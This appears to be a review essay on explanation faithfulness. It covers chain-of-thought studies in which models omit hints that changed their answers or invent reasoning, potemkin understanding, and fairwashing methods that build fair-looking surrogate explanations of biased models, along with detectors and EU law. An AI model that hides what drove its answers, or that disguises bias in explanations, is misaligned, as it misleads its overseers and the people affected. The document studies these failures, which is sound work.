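In a 2025 paper, revised in November 2026, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't explain a model's answer unless someone has verified it by other means. Many researchers skip this step. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on the text as an account of what happens inside the model, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

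On one view, the steps in a faithful text must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must result from those steps and not from some hidden factor, and the text must disclose every critical cause. It doesn't have to describe every internal computation. Ideally the reasoning would also be sound, although a faithful account of bad reasoning wouldn't be.

This definition requires disclosure, so a text that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful even if everything in it is true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A text has to compress what the network did, so it may describe part of the process accurately and still leave out the hint.

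They first ran the hint test on three small models and got the usual poor result. The test labelled at least 80% of the texts unfaithful in every combination of model, task and hint. They then examined those texts in other ways.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. In another experiment, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed when it wrote no chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma-3-4B did better on the first test and worse on the second, so these alternative measures don't always agree either.

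Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k texts would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled texts that lead to the hinted answer, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, the result was close to 90% with 16 texts. The other two models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the suggested answer, sampling more texts made little difference.

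Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the texts were incomplete, but this measure can't fall as more texts are sampled, and it rises whenever some of them mention the hint, for whatever reason. If only 10 out of 100 texts mention it, the measure is 10% for one text and 84% for 16. So the experiment shows that a model can mention the professor, but someone who reads a single text usually won't see it do so.

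Their last experiment is more informative because it separates a hint's direct effect from its effect through the text the model writes. Suppose that, given the original question and the text it wrote in response, a model assigns the hinted answer a probability of 10%. If we add the hint but keep that text, the probability rises to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If we instead leave out the hint but use the text the model wrote with the hint present, the probability is 35%, so the effect through the text is 25 points.

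The professor hint's effect through the text was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three tasks, even though the texts never mentioned the professor. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. The texts therefore influenced the models' decisions, rather than just being added after the decisions were made.

But a text can contribute to a decision and still leave out the reason for it. Suppose the manager who wanted to hire a friend first wrote a memo praising the friend's degree, then found the memo convincing. The memo would be one cause of the decision, but its readers would not learn about the friendship.

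Zaman and Srivastava's counts of mentions are unreliable, because the model they used as a judge found only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated the dots and forgetting experiments with texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. Tests on two larger models gave broadly similar results, and the hint test still labelled at least 65% of texts unfaithful.

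### Which omissions matter

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues call a text actively misleading if it presents a different decision process from the one that produced the answer, as when a model invents arithmetic to reach a hinted number. They are more lenient about unmentioned shortcuts like those in the addition example, which they call "lossy, not false". That seems too lenient for the claim about carrying the 1, because the researchers didn't find that step.

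Zaman and Srivastava don't consider it serious in itself when a chain of thought omits a hint. They would worry if the chain of thought had no effect on the answer, or if the model never mentioned an influence however many times it tried. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

The hint test only counts cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. If someone asks why the model chose C rather than B in one of these cases, the hint is the main thing they need to know. Omitting it isn't a false statement, but it leaves their question unanswered, even if every sentence in the text is true.

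Lack of space does not explain the omission well, at least in reasoning models. In Young's study, the models' median chains of thought ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, and a dozen words are enough to mention a professor. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest chains of thought but acknowledged the hint 56.9% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B, whose chains were about a quarter as long, acknowledged it 84.9% of the time.

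In their 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues answer the objection in one sentence, saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. This reply doesn't address whether the hint test measures unfaithfulness.

### Does the text carry everything that affects the answer?

Several papers from 2026 try to measure completeness separately. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer as a sequence. Ideally, everything in the prompt that affects the answer passes through the chain of thought.

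- **Sufficiency:** the text settles the answer, so H(A|C) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after reading the text.
- **Completeness:** the prompt adds nothing more, so I(P; A|C) is close to zero. This is how much of the remaining uncertainty the prompt would remove.
- **Necessity:** changing the text changes the answer.

Suppose a model sees a question equally often with and without a hint. It writes the same text each time, but chooses option C with the hint and option B without it. Someone who reads only the text has 1 bit of uncertainty about which answer will follow. Seeing the prompt would remove that uncertainty, so I(P; A|C), the information the prompt adds about the answer once the text is known, is 1 bit and the text is incomplete. If the model instead wrote "The professor says C, so I'll choose C" whenever it saw the hint, a reader could predict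 the answer from the text alone, and I(P; A|C) would be zero.

However, the measure can detect influences that bypass the text, but not influences that shape the text without appearing in it. For example, the model could respond to the hint with a one-sided argument that ends "so the answer is C" and never mentions the professor. This text would still count as complete because it settles the answer.

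Jia and colleagues can only estimate these quantities, either by blocking the model's access to the prompt or the text, or by calculating how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each. To check the estimates, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. The sensitivity and sufficiency measures ranked the two models in the expected order, but a necessity measure based on blocking the text reversed the order. This check is weak because a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time. It also relies on the hint test, which is itself disputed.

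In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) take each step of a model's written reasoning and work out which earlier steps it needs according to its content, then measure which earlier steps the model's prediction depends on. If earlier steps supply 10 bits of information about later ones, but only 8 come from the steps that the text presents as support, the remaining 20% counts as unfaithful.

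They found that models were less certain of an answer when it depended more on steps not cited as support for it. This dependence had a weak or inconsistent link with correctness, so a correct answer is little reason to think the text shows how the model reached it. Their measure takes the problem statement as given, so it isn't designed to detect a hint hidden there.

A third paper, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), tests whether individual reasoning steps are necessary to the answer. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on a set of medical questions.

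The paper calls the reasoning of the general-purpose models "decorative", but an unnecessary step can still be true, as the √144 example shows. The model may have several ways to reach the answer, and the text describes one of them. Whether the model needs written steps also depends on the task. It can probably tell whether a film review is positive without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without recording the intermediate results.

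### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Models also explain subjects other than themselves, such as rhyme schemes or game theory. If a student explains a concept clearly, teachers usually conclude that the student understands it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference may fail for language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that human misunderstandings of a concept are few and predictable. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. A small set of questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. But a model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, and then it could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this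 potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept, a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing gives 1. They also failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

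To test whether the models were at least consistent, the researchers asked them to produce examples and, in a separate query, to judge those examples. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from about 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

In a broader test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, then graded those answers. Their grades conflicted with their own answers about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower limit on potemkin understanding, since a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But a conflict could also come from a slip in answering or grading rather than from misunderstanding a concept.

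One objection is that people can also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a definition alone may not be a good test of understanding, and that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times first. They therefore ran a simulation in which models also had to classify some examples correctly to pass. This improved later performance only modestly. But the standard for later performance was high, because a model had to get ten further questions right. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

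Another objection is that the tasks may also be hard for people. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Scores from people who had passed the same keystones would be more convincing.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates probably overstate the problem in current models. But the best models scored lower when Kelly and colleagues required consistent answers, which suggests that performance is still uneven, although those tests didn't check whether models can apply their own definitions.

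Even in the older results, the models classified about 73% of examples correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so these results don't show that they understood nothing. The definitions were misleading mainly about how much the models understood, because someone who read them would have expected far fewer mistakes.

### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Models can also succeed at a task while giving an incorrect explanation of why they succeeded. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model make changes to improve a result and explain why each change should work. An action counted as successful if the result improved, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted.

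| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one case from the first task, the model predicted that a change would speed up the program by reducing cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate barely moved from 22.2%. In the second task, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix increased the test error by about 50%.

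Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on what the model can observe. The causes of a program's speed are mostly hidden inside the processor, so the model relies on rules of thumb that often work for reasons it can't check. When it trains a network, it has direct access to the relevant measurements, but identifying a problem doesn't always show how to fix it.

The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the study can't show that visibility is the cause. It also assumed that requiring a fixed format made the explanations coherent, without measuring whether they were. Checking a prediction against a measurement is only a rough test of an explanation, since the measurement may change for another reason.

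Still, the first task resembles the addition example, in which Claude found the right sum but misdescribed its method. A wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a working mechanism. Chacón Sartori cites a 1977 study in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people, too, gave plausible reasons for their choices that didn't match how they had made them.

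## When is it wrong to give people a simplified explanation?

A bank that explains a refusal usually wants the applicant to accept it, and a company that explains its model to a regulator wants approval. An explanation that fits what people already believe may serve these aims better than an accurate one.

### Describing and persuading

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation has the highest fidelity its form allows, meaning that its outputs match the model's as closely as possible. If the form is a decision tree with at most ten levels, for example, it is the tree within that limit that agrees with the model most often. A persuasive explanation gives up some fidelity to suit its audience, for example by leaving out a factor that people don't expect.

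Persuasion in this sense needn't be dishonest. For Herman, even shortening an explanation so that people can follow it counts as persuasion. But Herman also treats a size limit as part of an explanation's form, so the same ten-level tree could be either descriptive or persuasive.

Herman worries mainly that testing explanations on people rewards persuasion. People tend to understand and trust explanations that match their expectations, even when those expectations are wrong. For example, if the people testing explanations of a lender's model believe lenders ignore age, they may prefer an explanation that omits the lender's stricter rule for applicants under 25. Researchers publish methods that score well and others copy them, so a field could drift towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it.

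This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies more to some tests than to others. If participants had to predict the model's decision about a 24-year-old, those given the explanation without the age rule would do worse.

As a remedy, Herman suggests that researchers first fit the most accurate explanation they can, such as a 40-level tree, and check it against the model by computer. Only then would they simplify it for readers, perhaps by cutting it to ten levels. Anyone could then measure how much less accurate the simplified version is.

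### Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

After discussing Herman's concerns, Gilpin and colleagues say it is unethical to simplify a description of a system to increase trust if users can't understand the limits of the simplification. They consider it worse if someone has designed the explanation to hide the system's undesirable features.

Misleading explanations are easy to produce. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company whose customers complain of unfair decisions and demand an explanation. The company responds with a surrogate model that looks fairer than the one it uses. They use "fairwashing" to mean giving people the false impression that a model is fair.

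They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules with a low score on this formula:

score = (1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A larger β puts more weight on looking fair, and a larger λ favours shorter lists. The researchers ran the program on two models. One used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend. They then chose the list that agreed with the model most often among those that showed less than half its unfairness.

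| Model | Gap in the model's predictions | Gap in the explanation's predictions | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (women and men) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (racial groups) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The explanation of the reoffending model is a poor disguise, because it gives the wrong answer for one person in four. Single decisions were easier to disguise. The researchers selected 2,634 women whom the income model had placed in the lower group, and for whom the model treated men and women similar to them differently. For each woman, the program found rules that gave the same result but showed no gap between the men and women similar to her.

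Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether this kind of explanation fools people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant should count when predicting whether it is safe to grant bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, and produced three explanations of it that each agreed with the model in more than 97% of cases.

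Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
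| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

With only about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The jump from 10% to 70% is harder to dismiss as chance, and the reasons participants gave also mostly concerned race and gender. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most people still trusted a model they would have rejected if they had seen its rules.

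An explanation can leave out race and still match a model that uses race, because other facts can carry the same information. If everyone in one postcode is black and everyone in another is white, a rule about postcodes gives the same results as a rule about race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it agrees with the model in every case.

### Can an auditor tell?

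A surrogate's fidelity to the model it explains is therefore a poor test of honesty. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) made surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the models they explained. These surrogates agreed with the models in more than 90% of cases on three datasets and more than 81% on a fourth, nearly as often as surrogates made without trying to look fair. They also worked about as well for people outside the group that had demanded the explanation.

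In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues suggest looking at where a surrogate makes its mistakes. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. Suppose also that an honest surrogate wrongly rejects 10% of the people the model approved and wrongly approves 10% of those the model rejected, regardless of their sex. The surrogate then approves 58% of men and 42% of women, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 16.

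A dishonest company could instead use a surrogate that wrongly rejects 20% of the approved men and wrongly approves 20% of the rejected women, with the other error rates still at 10%. This reduces the gap to 4 points. The surrogate still agrees with the model 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the honest one, but its mistakes now favour women. The researchers' detector, FRAUD-Detect, compares the error rates for the two groups and treats a large difference as a sign of manipulation. In their tests, a company that knew about the detector could no longer get the gap below 10 points without being caught.

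In this example, even the honest surrogate understates the model's unfairness. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever an imperfect surrogate has the same error rates for both groups. They conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the underlying model is unfair. A surrogate could avoid the problem if its mistakes widened the gap between the groups, but a company defending its model has no reason to choose such a surrogate.

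Other detectors have had mixed success. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced AXE, which scores an explanation by how well the factors it marks as important predict the model's output. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested AXE on the attack by Slack and colleagues, which makes LIME and SHAP hide a model's use of race, and reported that AXE always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. But a score based on prediction would probably be less reliable if a postcode predicted the output as well as race did. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes an audit that looks for inconsistencies between two sources of information about a model. It detected 37% to 80% of manipulations, depending on the technique.

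### A note that nobody reads

The principle proposed by Gilpin and colleagues clearly condemns a company that disguises a biased model, but other cases are harder.

Suppose a lender tells all its customers "you need a score above 10" and describes the stricter rule for applicants under 25 in a note on page four. The lender simplified the rule to be clear, not to gain trust, and anyone who read the note would understand the limits. The principle therefore doesn't seem to forbid this. But if hardly anyone reads the note, many 24-year-olds will apply for loans they can't get.

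The experiments on over-reading suggest that people often miss the limits of an explanation, and the bail study suggests that a warning may not help much. So it isn't enough that users could understand the limits. The lender should find out what users actually conclude and correct common, harmful mistakes, which in this case only requires moving one sentence to the first page.

### A true answer chosen to hide something

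Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman called Alice whose loan application fails. The lender, Bob, tells her she would have succeeded if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, and Alice gets the loan two years later. But she would also have got it the first time if she had been a man, and Bob left that out on purpose.

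Gilpin and colleagues would presumably condemn Bob for hiding an undesirable feature of the model. But he didn't simplify anything, because the answer he gave involves two changes and the answer he hid involves only one. He did wrong by concealing a fact that Alice could have used to challenge the decision.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving a counterfactual that doesn't rank first by the provider's real criterion, such as making the fewest changes. An auditor sees only the criterion the provider states, and the provider may have picked it after looking at the options. In one example, the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender. If the provider instead claims to minimise the total size of the changes, a counterfactual that leaves gender alone ranks first. Both criteria are reasonable and commonly used.

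A simulated provider claimed to give the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, marital status or relationship. An auditor who checked ten explanations would have found nothing wrong, but among 100 explanations, eight broke the stated rule.

Even those eight could be hard to spot unless the auditor could rerun the whole procedure. Many programs search for counterfactuals partly at random, and changing the random starting point often made more difference than avoiding the sensitive facts. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that each industry fix its criteria and procedures in advance. An auditor can confirm that a stated procedure produces a given explanation, but not that the provider never tried other procedures and discarded the results.

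### A simplification that lowers trust

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, the court risk tool, of racial bias. Part of its evidence was a linear formula that approximated the tool's scores, in which race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that this formula didn't explain COMPAS. The tool doesn't appear to be linear, and it may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. ProPublica also reported, without relying on the formula, that false alarms were more common for black defendants.

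If Rudin is right, ProPublica's formula was misleading because it included race, which the model may not have used. The explanations in the bail study had the opposite flaw, leaving out race when the model used it. The principle doesn't cover ProPublica's formula because it applies only to simplifications meant to increase trust. A journalist who makes an honest mistake is less blameworthy than a company that deliberately disguises its model, but readers are misinformed either way. Courts might also abandon a useful tool, or keep a bad one after fixing the wrong problem.

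These cases suggest that it is wrong to give people a simplified or selective explanation whenever you can foresee that they will trust the system much more, or much less, than they would if they knew what you had left out. The purpose of the explanation then affects how much blame its author deserves, but not whether the explanation was acceptable.

### Several levels of detail

Gilpin and colleagues recommend letting people choose between simple explanations and more complete ones. A lender could start with "you need a score above 10", then give the age rule, then the full formula.

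They also want researchers to judge explanation methods across this whole range. Suppose one method matches a model 90% of the time with three rules and does no better with more. Another matches it 85% of the time with three rules and 99% with thirty. A test that allowed only three rules would favour the first method, even though the second is better for someone who needs greater accuracy.

A small follow-up to the bail study supports this approach. Six other law students could explore several explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model, which is close to the result for people who saw the model's own rules.

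But those students were studying law and judging a bail model, so they had good reason to ask about race. Someone who doesn't suspect a problem may never look past the first level, so that level still has to be acceptable on its own. Extra levels also don't help if the company has disguised all of them.

### Should we explain these systems at all?

Rudin would avoid the problem by using only readable models for high-stakes decisions. The bail study also supports this, because its "black box" was really a readable set of rules. The rules were right in 83% of cases, and nearly everyone who read them rejected them.

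Rudin also gives practical reasons to prefer a readable model. COMPAS uses 130 or more facts about each defendant, and if each fact has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. Mistakes are easier to notice when the model is a few simple rules. Judges can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

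Babic and colleagues reply that readable models are hard to build for text and images, and that for some tasks there may be no simple model that performs equally well. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Rudin's claim that readable models are usually just as accurate is mainly about data organised into meaningful categories, such as age and number of arrests. Many lending and bail decisions rely on such data, so Rudin's advice is practical there. It is harder to follow when a system reads medical scans or job applications. Even where the advice is practical, companies may resist it, because it is hard to charge for each prediction when customers could apply the three rules themselves.

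Robbins (2019) takes a stricter view in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. Robbins thinks the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, not the kind of system that makes it, so many uses of AI need no explanation. But if a decision does need one, as a loan refusal does, Robbins says machine learning shouldn't make it, because an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and then we could write them into an ordinary program.

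This last step does not follow. A lender might know that income and debt are acceptable considerations and race is not, without knowing how much weight to give the acceptable ones. Machine learning can find those weights, and an explanation can still help people check that the model doesn't use any unacceptable considerations.

Babic and colleagues propose justifying models instead of explaining them. On their account, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They compare this to an appeals court, which checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, but doesn't investigate the judge's true motives. They also point out that people trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

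To show that understanding isn't enough for trust either, they imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donor organs that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. People who understood this system would trust it less.

But that is a good reason to want explanations. If the system were opaque, the penalty might affect too few patients to show up in statistics about who receives organs, and the institution could sincerely offer a wrong justification. A justification is also little help to an applicant who suspects that the lender recorded the wrong debt. They may accept that the lending system is fair overall and still need to know which figures it used.

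The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations because, when an institution has power over them, they need to know enough to look after their own interests. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. People might use an explanation to plan ahead, correct an error or challenge an unfair rule, so an omission can be judged by whether it stops them from doing these things. A rejected applicant doesn't need to know the value of every neuron to do them, but does need to know about the age rule or the debt figure that the lender used.

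### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are made entirely by automated systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Companies may make such decisions only in certain circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. The person can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

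Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) notes that the GDPR never explicitly states a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, in the non-binding introductory text. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a long dispute among scholars over whether the GDPR creates a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

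On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The company can't meet this duty by handing over its algorithm or a formula that the person can't use. So a list of a network's weights would not be enough, even though it is a complete explanation.

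Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal either. A company that wants to protect one must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person should receive.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a kind of counterfactual explanation, so Bob's trick could be a problem here too. A lender that hid its use of gender would have trouble claiming it had explained the principles it actually applied, but the applicant would first have to find out that gender was used.

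The EU's AI Act adds two requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions based on such a system ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's 2024 timetable set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

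### Does the law demand the impossible?

Rao argues that some rules on explanation come close to demanding the mathematically impossible. According to Rao's "regulatory impossibility" theorem, regulators can't combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible errors in those explanations. Rao suggests that Article 13 may be contradictory for complex models, because it requires a system to stay accurate and people to be able to interpret its output.

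But an accurate system is different from an error-free explanation. None of these European rules requires a short description that predicts a model's output for every possible input. They use words like "sufficiently", "meaningful" and "main elements", which allow an explanation to be selective. The Court's phrase "actually applied" requires the explanation to be true, but the theorems allow a short statement to be both true and incomplete. Rao's argument is also strongest for worst-case error, so a regulator that tolerated a few wrong answers might be asking for something achievable.

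In practice, a company using a neural network may not know which principles the network applies. The company could fit a surrogate model, but the surrogate may reach the same decisions in a different way. If courts interpret "actually applied" strictly, many popular explanation methods might not meet that standard. Companies would then have a strong reason to follow Rudin's advice and use readable models for these decisions.

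Rao describes three ways for regulators to respond to the theorem. They could allow only models simple enough to explain, accept some error in explanations, or stop requiring that people be able to understand a model. Rudin's proposal is close to the first option, and the proposal by Babic and colleagues partly resembles the third. Rao also suggests allowing less error where the risks are higher, and setting separate requirements for each purpose. A regulator could, for example, require explanations of loan decisions to be right for 99% of applicants under 25. Nobody can compute how short an adequate explanation could be, so the regulator couldn't use the theorem to determine in advance whether a particular model could meet such a standard, and would have to ask companies to try.

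Suzuki and Wang advise governments to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful, and to ask for explanations of only the parts that matter. This advice is sensible for large language models, as long as the regulated company doesn't decide which parts matter. It is too pessimistic for simpler systems, some of which people can explain completely. A company could also use the advice as an excuse for leaving out something embarrassing. But the theorems only justify omissions that make an explanation short enough to use, and a statement like "applicants under 25 need a higher score" is short enough to include.
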